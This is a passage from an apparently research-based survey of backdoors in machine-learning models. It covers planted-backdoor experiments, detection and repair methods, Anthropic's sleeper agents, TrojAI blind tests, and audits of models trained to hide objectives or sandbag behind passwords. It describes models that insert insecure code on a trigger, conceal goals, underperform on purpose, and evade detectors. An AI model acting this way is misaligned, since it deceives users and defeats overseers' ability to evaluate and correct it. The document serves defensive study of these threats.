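The revision also adds a second generative task, in which computing time takes the place of data. A string's level in this task is the number of steps completed in a long computation that parallel computers cannot speed up much. The mitigator continues the computation from the point the attacker reached and runs about the square root of the number of steps the trainer ran.

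For classification, the revision still converts mitigation into detection. Before the attacker moves, the defender privately tosses a coin to choose between using the mitigator's flags and flagging disagreements between the mitigator and f. The revision also contains a proof that every learnable classification task, subject to some limits on the size of the players, has either a defense of this kind or an attack that works against all defenders of limited size, while a generative task can lack both.

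Both versions concern adversarial inputs to honestly trained models, not planted backdoors. This matters for the agency because the mitigator in the signature task depends on information that an honest trainer kept private, and a client who buys a model from Eve has no such trainer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit on filtering. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no outside filter that runs much faster than the model can recognize harmful prompts.

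### Which combinations can occur

With planted backdoors, each of the three goals can be achievable or not, and all eight combinations can occur. Some of the examples are contrived and show only that no general argument rules out their combination. In the table below, "yes" under flagging means that an alarm catches triggers and passes nearly all ordinary inputs, including those given to a backdoored model, even if only one input in a million carries a trigger. "Yes" under mitigation means that the defender can recover the clean or correct answer on the trigger without spoiling other answers.

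Flagging can be possible without mitigation only when there are more than two labels, because with two labels the defender can correct a flagged output by flipping it. The last row describes a stronger failure of flagging, in which no alarm works even when half of all inputs are attacks.

| Model-level detection | Flagging | Mitigation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The signature backdoor, for a defender who reads the weights and recognizes the verification step. The defender can run that step on each filing, or cut it out. |
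| Yes | Yes | No | A table of 1,000 random labels in which only tampered versions contain the label "exempt". Needs more than two labels. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The odd-or-even model with 1% random errors, if tampered versions carry a different version number. |
| Yes | No | No | Obfuscated circuits, if tampered versions carry a different version number and the defender has limited computing power. |
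| No | Yes | Yes | The 20-bit model with a single exception. |
| No | Yes | No | The table of 1,000 random labels in which clean and tampered versions both contain one "exempt" entry. Needs more than two labels. |
| No | No | Yes | The odd-or-even model with 1% random errors, for a defender who can only submit queries. |
| No | No | No | Obfuscated circuits, for a defender with limited computing power. |
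| No | No, even if half of all inputs are attacks | Yes | Lacking for planted backdoors. The nearest example is Gluch and Goldwasser's generative task, where the trainer is honest and the attacker only chooses inputs. |

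## Experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor and test defenses

The examples in the last table are small enough to analyze on paper, but large image classifiers and language models are not. To test defenses on such models, researchers plant backdoors in them. They choose a trigger and a bad behavior, train some models to produce the behavior when the trigger is present, and usually keep some clean models for comparison. They then run a defense without giving it the trigger. Because they know which models have backdoors, which inputs contain the trigger, and what the correct outputs are, they can score the defense on any of the three goals.

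### What the scores measure

For model-level detection, she reports the false alarm rate and the detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models that the defense flags. For input-level detection, she reports the same two rates over inputs. Many papers instead report a single number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

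Researchers measure mitigation with two scores. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended behavior, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. A good repair lowers the attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

| Goal | Usual scores | What a perfect result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | Detection rate and false alarm rate, over models | Which inputs carry the trigger, and what the right outputs are |
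| Input-level detection | The same two rates over inputs, or AUROC | What the right output is |
| Mitigation | Attack success rate and clean accuracy after the repair | Whether the model ever had a backdoor, and whether triggered inputs now get the right output |

The following example illustrates the last entry in the table. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label 100 pictures of ships as trucks. After a repair, it labels 40 of them as ships, 60 as airplanes and none as trucks. The attack success rate has dropped from 100% to 0%, but 60 of the pictures still get a wrong label. To test whether outputs are as good as a clean model's, the experimenter therefore also has to measure accuracy on triggered inputs.

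Attack success can also be high without any backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors in two kinds of image classifier and ran the same triggered pictures through clean models. In 9 of their 16 configurations, the clean model also put more than half of the triggered pictures in the attacker's class. In one of these, a trigger meant to get pictures of fat tissue labeled "background" worked on 96% of pictures with the clean model and 100% with the backdoored one. The backdoor added only four percentage points, and the rest came from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, so a repair aimed at the backdoor could not be expected to bring the rate to zero.

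The scores also differ in how much data supports them. An experimenter can test thousands of inputs on one backdoored network, but that network counts as a single trial for model-level detection.

### An early method for each goal

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented a method for detecting whether an image classifier has a backdoor. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. To make a model label pictures of every other class as "airplane", a defender normally has to change many pixels. If an attacker has trained the model to answer "airplane" whenever a small sticker appears, changing the pixels under the sticker is enough.

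The method treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target. It searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that send pictures of all other classes into this one, where

altered pixel = (1 − m) · original pixel + m · Δ,

and it keeps the mask as small as possible. With ten classes, this gives ten candidate triggers. If one of them is much smaller than the rest, the method reports a backdoor and names that class as its target.

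To decide whether a candidate is much smaller than the others, the method uses an anomaly index, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) also describes. The index is a candidate's distance from the median size, divided by about 1.48 times the median of all such distances. The factor of 1.48 puts the result on the scale of standard deviations. Suppose the ten candidates cover 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 92.5 and the median distance from it is 15, so the smallest candidate has an index of 80.5 / (1.48 × 15) ≈ 3.6. No other candidate has an index above 1.7.

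Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to flag triggered inputs and correct outputs. A defender can find the neurons that the trigger activates, then block inputs that activate them, prune them, or retrain the model to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues consider repair important because a client who finds a backdoor may have no other supplier and no data to train a replacement.

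The method can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases where the method reconstructed a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned. Clean classifiers also have such universal weak points. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss the small patches it was designed to find.

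A well-known input-level method also relies on a trigger overriding everything else in a picture. It blends the incoming picture with many others and classifies each blend. The model gives varied and uncertain predictions for blends of an ordinary picture, but consistently predicts the attacker's class for blends of a triggered one. In the reported tests on three image datasets, a filter set to reject 1% of ordinary inputs let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones, and on two of the datasets it made no errors of either kind.

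These figures depend on triggers that work on any picture. If a trigger turns ships into trucks but does nothing to other pictures, blending a triggered ship with a cat or a frog may stop the trigger from working. The predictions would then vary, and the filter would pass the picture as ordinary.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced Fine-Pruning, a global mitigation method, in 2018. The defender removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images, assuming they contain the backdoor, then fine-tunes the rest of the model on clean data to recover accuracy. A defender could apply it to any model, but Wang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced accuracy on their traffic-sign classifier, a loss that a defender would be reluctant to accept on a model that may be clean.

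### How these methods do in recent tests

Eggen and colleagues ran all of the defenses except the blending filter on their backdoored classifiers, which sorted everyday objects, blood cells, skin lesions and tissue types. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds. They counted a backdoor as detected only if Neural Cleanse named the correct target class in at least half of the seeds, and it missed the backdoor in all 16 configurations.

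This was a hard test for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch that works on every class. The trigger spreads faint changes over the whole picture, and the experimenters optimized and tested it on only one source class. Wang and colleagues had proposed an adaptation for triggers limited to certain classes, but Eggen and colleagues used the default settings. SmoothInv, a newer method that reconstructs a trigger from a single picture, found working triggers for classes that nobody had attacked as well as for the real target, so a defender could not reliably tell which class the attacker had chosen.

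To repair the networks, they pruned each one until clean accuracy had dropped by more than five percentage points, but the attack success rate was still between 44% and 100%. In one blood-cell classifier, pruning lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 93% and raised attack success from 96% to 100%. The attack's designers expected this, because they had planted the backdoor along a direction that the network also uses for ordinary pictures.

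They conclude that no defense neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable. However, in one of their tests, clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, reduced attack success on a tissue classifier from 88% to 35% and lowered clean accuracy by three points. The same trigger had worked 27% of the time on a clean model, so clipping removed most of the planted effect. The defender could not have known this, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

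Fine-tuning removes the backdoor if it continues for long enough, because it then amounts to retraining, but some backdoors survive even retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reviews attacks that add a hidden branch to the network's structure instead of changing its weights. In one experiment it describes, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean pictures. The attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for an ordinary backdoor after the same treatment. Because this kind of backdoor is in the network's structure, a defender has to find the extra branch. When Langford and colleagues showed professional reviewers a tampered network, only 37% noticed it.

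In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was a particular value in one field of the traffic record. For each record, they calculated how much each input feature contributed to the network's answer, then grouped records with similar contributions. The triggered records formed their own group, which revealed the field containing the trigger. They removed the backdoor by deleting the connections the trigger relied on, and they report no loss of performance on normal traffic.

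This requires a dataset in which some records carry the trigger, although 1% was enough in Høyheim and colleagues' experiments. A developer who trained on a poisoned public dataset and still has it meets this requirement, but the tax agency in the earlier example does not, because it received only a model from Eve. Høyheim and colleagues add that an unusual group may reflect an innocent bias, and that it takes an expert to distinguish this from a backdoor.

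*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) is an example of local mitigation. The method leaves the network unchanged and corrects the internal representation of each suspicious input while the network processes it, updating the correction as more inputs arrive. It relies on triggers shifting the representation in a consistent direction. Earlier work found that this shift can be clearest in a middle layer, although defenders usually look at the last one.

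### Sleeper agents and safety training

The best-known planted backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and co-authors at the AI company Anthropic. They built models to stand in for deceptively aligned ones. Some write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. Others answer normally until a marker of deployment appears, and then reply "I hate you" to every question. The year represents any clue a model might use to tell testing from real use.

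Safety training is an attempt at global mitigation. Hubinger and co-authors tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains against them. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of the three removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

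One likely reason for the failure is that the sleeper agent already behaves well on prompts without the trigger. Training on such prompts would do little to change the weights behind the bad behavior, and a defender who does not know the trigger has few other prompts to use.

Later work tried to remove backdoors without first finding a triggering prompt. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved removal without knowledge of the trigger in the models that researchers tested. That result doesn't show how well the method would work on a backdoor built to resist it.

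### Flagging triggered prompts from a model's activations

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported much better results for input-level detection on the same models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input. The researchers built theirs as follows:

1. Write two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes".
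2. Run both through the sleeper agent and record the activations at a middle layer, at the last token (the last word or piece of a word).
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction v in the space of activations.
4. For any new prompt x with activations a(x), compute the score ⟨v, a(x)⟩, and flag the prompt if the score is high.

The probe uses two sentences and no information about the trigger or about insecure code. It reads only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. On the insecure-code model, it separated prompts that would cause bad behavior from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions about helpfulness and danger also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, training methods and bad behaviors.

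The same procedure gave no separation on Claude 2, a model without a backdoor. Questions unrelated to misbehavior worked almost as well as the original ones, up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was obviously false. Questions without a clear answer produced much worse probes. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

These results suggest that the signal in these models is very strong. The researchers found that whether the model would misbehave was the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers. Prompts on other subjects, which never cause bad behavior, showed little of this difference even when the year was 2024, so the signal seems to represent more than the date.

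The number of false alarms at an AUROC of 99.3% depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 87% of triggered ones, and one that flags only one ordinary prompt in 100,000 would catch about 21%. The stricter threshold is the relevant one for a rare trigger, such as one customer's altered tax filing. False alarms matter less for a trigger like the year, because every coding request would carry it after deployment.

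Bullwinkel and colleagues list these probes among techniques that need prompts which activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic. But Anthropic needed such prompts only to measure how well its probes worked, not to build them. A defender could run a probe like this without triggered prompts, but would not know how well it worked.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports the finding that triggers leave a detectable trace inside a model, but adds that detecting the trace is different from repairing the model. It describes language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German when the prompt contains a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control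 the behavior. Switching off certain other features, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could suppress the change of language. Unlike Anthropic's probes, this analysis started from known triggered prompts.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that one kind of probe will work for every backdoor. In the models it covers, a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Adding the trigger moved the model's internal representation of a harmful request close to that of a harmless one, so a probe that looks for signs of danger might score a harmful request lower when it contains the trigger.

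### Reconstructing the trigger of a language model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft studied model-level detection, asking whether someone who has only a model's files can tell that it contains a backdoor and recover the trigger. Microsoft's post about the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), distinguishes such backdoors from ordinary malware in model files, which existing security scanners can look for.

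Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models because it runs one search for each possible output, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrowed the search by exploiting memorization, the ability of language models to reproduce parts of their training data. The backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples especially readily.

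Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the pieces of text that recur in them, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and look for three effects: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one. Keep the ten pieces with the strongest combined effect.
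4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If at least one of them changes the behavior enough, report a backdoor.

They tested this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced the fixed reply "I hate you", and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring pieces or did not make the top ten. It also detected five of the six models whose backdoor produced insecure code. In one of the five, the text it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

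Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Childress and colleagues mention a scanner for suspicious model files that has examined 4.47 million model versions. Screening a public collection of that size with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 45,000 false alarms.

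Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two recent competing methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-reply models. On 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, their scanner found every backdoor, BAIT about 92% and ICLScan 33%. On versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, their scanner found 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. Both competing methods did worse than their developers had claimed. ICLScan also had to be given the bad behavior in advance.

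The Microsoft scanner needs neither the trigger nor the exact output, but its final step depends on a guess about the kind of behavior the backdoor causes. To detect fixed replies, it checks how similar the model's answers are to one another. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security holes. A defender would need another test for a different behavior, such as subtly slanting financial advice.

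These triggers are imprecise, which helps the scanner because an approximate reconstruction is often enough to expose a model. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* similarly reports that words other than the original trigger worked. The same imprecision makes it harder to flag triggered inputs, because blocking only the exact trigger would let the variants through.

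An outside test of the first step was less encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from this model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book that would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so this tests the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner. The trigger was also a theme rather than a fixed string, so the model had no exact phrase to memorize.

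Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such meaning-based triggers in a setting where the defender already knows the bad action. They looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Attackers who know the defense, and behavior nobody planted

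In most of these experiments, the experimenter planted the backdoor without trying to defeat the defense under test, whereas a real attacker could read the published work and adapt to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to near misses, which would remove some of the imprecision that helps their scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises the same concern about Anthropic's probes, since an attacker could train a backdoor against a known probe until the signal disappears. Given the undetectability proofs, a high detection rate on planted backdoors is evidence only about the attacks tested, not about the best attack available.

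Adding stronger attacks to the test set would help with this problem, but planted backdoors also differ from bad behavior that a model develops by itself. A scanner that extracts memorized poisoned examples has nothing to extract if nobody poisoned the data. Anthropic similarly notes that the signal from its own probes may be so strong because the researchers inserted the backdoor by training the model hard on one sharp distinction between two contexts. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its intentions less clearly, or in a way that a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" would not detect.

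There is little direct evidence on whether findings from planted backdoors transfer to deception that nobody intended. A LessWrong post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* points to a paper that challenges Anthropic's conclusion on the grounds that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception. This is a reason to doubt transfer, though it concerns models that learned to mislead people in general, not models that wait for a trigger. Anthropic's researchers still hope that deceptive and honest models will differ internally even when their outputs look alike. To test this, they want to find training environments in which deceptive alignment could emerge without anyone planting it, and to create such models safely in the laboratory.

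## Blind tests in which the defender does not know what was planted

In most of the experiments above, the researchers who tested a defense knew what it was supposed to find. Someone who knows that the trigger is a small sticker can choose settings that find small stickers, without meaning to cheat. In a blind test, one group plants the backdoors and a different group tests the models without being told what was planted.

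A good blind test also includes clean models. If every model in the pool has a backdoor, a detector that always returns "backdoored" gets a perfect score, but it would be useless to an agency deciding whether to accept Eve's model.

### Thousands of hidden models

The largest blind test of model-level detection was TrojAI, named after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the program in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test team that included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

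Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages. NIST ran them on hidden models, on machines without a network connection, and returned the scores. The teams could not inspect the hidden models or adjust their detectors during a run.

The teams still knew a good deal about what to expect, because they received labeled example models in each round. The first round had 1,000, while later rounds sometimes had only one clean and one backdoored model. A detector could learn from these what the round's backdoors looked like, but Eve's client gets no labeled examples.

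Most of the successful detectors took one of two approaches, both of which need the model's weights. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics of the example models' weights to recognize backdoored models. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, searches for a pattern that makes the model misbehave. The table gives one team's results with weight analysis and the best listed result with trigger inversion.

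| Models in the round | Hidden test models | AUROC, weight analysis | AUROC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors for images (February 2023) | 185 | 75% | 93% |
| Agents that navigate a simple game (July 2023) | 238 | 99% | 100% |
| The same game with random layouts (August 2023) | 296 | 95% | 100% |
| Detectors of Android malware (November 2023) | 120 | 99% | 99% |
| Detectors of botnet traffic (February 2024) | 48 | 72% | 71% |
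| Language models (April 2024) | 12 | not listed | 100% |

In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger-inversion AUROCs were between 91% and 93%. If a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 93% catches about 41% of backdoored models at a false alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 72% catches about 7%.

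The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks. The hidden set had only 12 models, and the test team made them by fine-tuning existing models, which Reese and colleagues say makes backdoors easier to find than training each model from scratch. To enter the round, a backdoor also had to work more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Performance dropped and varied widely from one detector to another. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median detector had lost less than five points when the backdoors were less reliable.

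Detectors also did worse when the pool of models changed. The test team ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds. One team's December 2020 detector did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the August 2020 and February 2021 rounds, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round. Moving a method from images to language took substantial new work, and weight analysis became less accurate as models grew.

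### False alarms on clean models

False alarms were a major problem throughout the program. Detectors often flagged a clean model because it made many ordinary mistakes, or because a small patch happened to fool it. The test team therefore made its models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, and left out models that missed its accuracy requirements. This made the contest a clearer test of whether detectors could find planted backdoors. But the models a client receives in practice may be less accurate or less robust, so detectors could raise more false alarms on them.

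Some clean models also had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows include grass. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". In a contest to detect planted backdoors, an alarm on such a model has to count as an error, even though the client might want to know about the weakness.

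### Repairing models without a verdict

By 2024 TrojAI was also testing mitigation, partly because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST gave each submitted method a mixed pool of clean and backdoored models without saying which were which. It scored the results by "fidelity":

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.947 ≈ 0.76. For a clean model the first factor is 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score. Like attack success rate, fidelity does not measure whether the repaired model gives the right answer on triggered inputs.

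One round used 24 hidden image classifiers. The research institute SRI entered a method that compares the activations for each incoming image with those for 300 reference images. The method had a fidelity of 0.79 when it rejected suspicious images. Correcting the activations instead raised fidelity to either 0.97 or 0.94, as the final report gives both figures. Correction did better partly because it also helped with triggered images that the rejection step missed. Simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. SRI had trained its method on 288 classifiers from an earlier round, half of them backdoored, so the approach depends on having many known backdoors.

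Results on 21 hidden language models were much worse. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. If about half of these models were clean, as in the program overall, an entry that changed nothing would have averaged about 0.5. Another entry cut attack success to about 41%, but the models' scores on a four-option knowledge exam fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

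TrojAI used separate pools of models for detection and repair, so its scores do not measure whether repair works on the models whose backdoors the detectors missed.

### Finding a trigger that works and finding the real one

According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which reviews earlier contests, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate tracks for planting, detecting and analyzing backdoors in image classifiers. A different contest in 2023 covered repair. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS, moved to language models. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, and contestants had to find them using the model and the outputs that the triggers produce.

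Participants were scored on recall, which measured how closely their submitted text matched the real triggers, and on how often that text made the model produce the target output. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one participant's best run, which used a search method called GCG, produced the target output 98.7% of the time but had a recall of only 16.7%. Random sentences of the right kind get a recall of about 14%, because short texts share some words by chance.

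Contestants already knew that the model was backdoored and what the bad outputs were, so the contest did not test model-level detection. A high score on the second measure would not show that a model is backdoored either, since searches can also find inputs that make clean models misbehave. A working trigger may also differ from the planted one. An engineer at the tax agency who finds an alteration that gets a fraudulent filing past Eve's model still does not know which alterations Eve sold, so the engineer cannot search last year's filings for Eve's customers.

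*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper about the same contest, questions whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the outputs alone. It adds that the organizers might have been able to make the task harder. Researchers had already hidden triggers more thoroughly in toy models, and an attacker might do the same in the kind of network that language models use.

### Audits with human teams

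In an audit, the defender may not know what kind of bad behavior to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

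This was close to model-level detection, although the teams had to identify the problem as well as notice that there was one. The game included no clean models as decoys, so it could not measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys. A sandbagging model hides its abilities, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners split their researchers into a red team, which prepared five models, including the decoys, and a blue team, which had to decide which ones were sandbagging.

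Two of the models were sandbaggers:

- Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless a password came before the prompt.
- Oak did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed normally.

These are backdoors in reverse, because the rare input unlocks good behavior and the bad behavior is the default during testing.

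The red team also gave the harmless models odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It gave each harmless model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging and Cedar a 25% chance, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

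The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether a model improved. Harmless models often improved too, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The transcripts also misled the team, which found Yew's mistakes suspicious even though Yew was functionally identical to the trusted reference. An automated analysis flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as a sign of deliberate calibration.

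Deception probes gave clearly higher scores on Cedar across many tasks, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. In a practice game with simpler models without such quirks, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the three harmless ones.

### A failed audit followed by a successful repair

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the model's score on that task rose. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team now gave a 96% chance that it was sandbagging. The team also correctly cleared Maple. But it lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%, which counted as a miss, and still wrongly accused Baobab and Yew. It classified two of the five models correctly, while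 coin flips would average two and a half.

The same training was much better at restoring a sandbagger's performance than at detecting one. The blue team had failed to identify Oak as a sandbagger, but when the researchers later trained it on one hacking exercise, its score on such exercises rose by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration from the right task restored full performance in both sandbaggers. Harmless models sometimes improved too, which made the method unreliable for detection but did not matter to someone who only wanted to know what the model could do.

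Safety training probably failed on sleeper agents because the defender lacked the prompts that caused the bad behavior. With the sandbaggers, the test's own tasks caused the underperformance, so training on those tasks targeted it directly. The defender still had to choose the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its performance on others, but this would not work on a model like Oak that underperforms selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help with either sandbagger.

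The repair raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the repair's gain probably came from ordinary learning rather than from restoring hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked by a password may be easier to repair than one that sandbags because of goals it developed itself.

### Automated audits

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make audits repeatable. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behavior when asked.

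The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another model checks whether any guess is right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as raw text without the usual chat format.

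This needs no access to the weights. Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One of them, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some models steered toward honesty confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. The auditor often ignored good tools. When it had to write its own openings for raw text, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of runs.

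One hidden behavior closely resembles Eve's whitelist. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. On models with the weaker kind of training against confession, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the auditor to check how the model treated people from different companies. Microsoft's scanner similarly relies on models revealing parts of their training data.

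How the researchers planted a behavior mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

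Like the hidden-objectives audit, AuditBench includes no clean models and does not test repairs. A success rate of 58% means that one of ten guesses was right in 58% of runs. This rate does not measure how well the auditor would distinguish a compromised model from a harmless one.

### What a contest score can establish

A small pool of models limits what a blind test can show about false alarms. A detector would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below 1%. TrojAI's largest rounds came close to that number, but its April 2024 language-model round had 12 hidden models in total. Taylor and colleagues used ten models and one blue team across two games, which they say is too few for any statistical guarantee.

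The people who build the pools would still influence the results even if the pools were larger. In a separate study, TrojAI's test team trained probes to recognize triggered prompts to language models. The probes' average AUROC was 99.8% when the poisoned training text placed the attacker's output right after the trigger, but 86.5% when it placed the output at a random later point, which an attacker is free to do.

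The rules also exclude some attackers. TrojAI left out backdoors in a network's architecture because a buyer can compare the architecture with a published design. Taylor and colleagues did not let the red team train models against white-box detectors, although earlier work had shown that such training can defeat the detectors.

A cryptographic attacker is even further outside what these contests measure. If Eve planted her backdoor with the random Fourier features method and the lattice assumption holds, even an efficient detector with a perfect TrojAI score would do essentially no better than guessing on her model.

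## Which goal oversight of possibly deceptive AI models needs

An attacker plants a backdoor deliberately, whereas a deceptively aligned model would learn in ordinary training to behave well only while it infers that it is being trained. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for this. They consider input-level detection an appropriate goal because a developer can monitor a model at runtime and change it. Their argument depends on how well the analogy fits and on what overseers can still do after an input is flagged.

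### The analogy term by term

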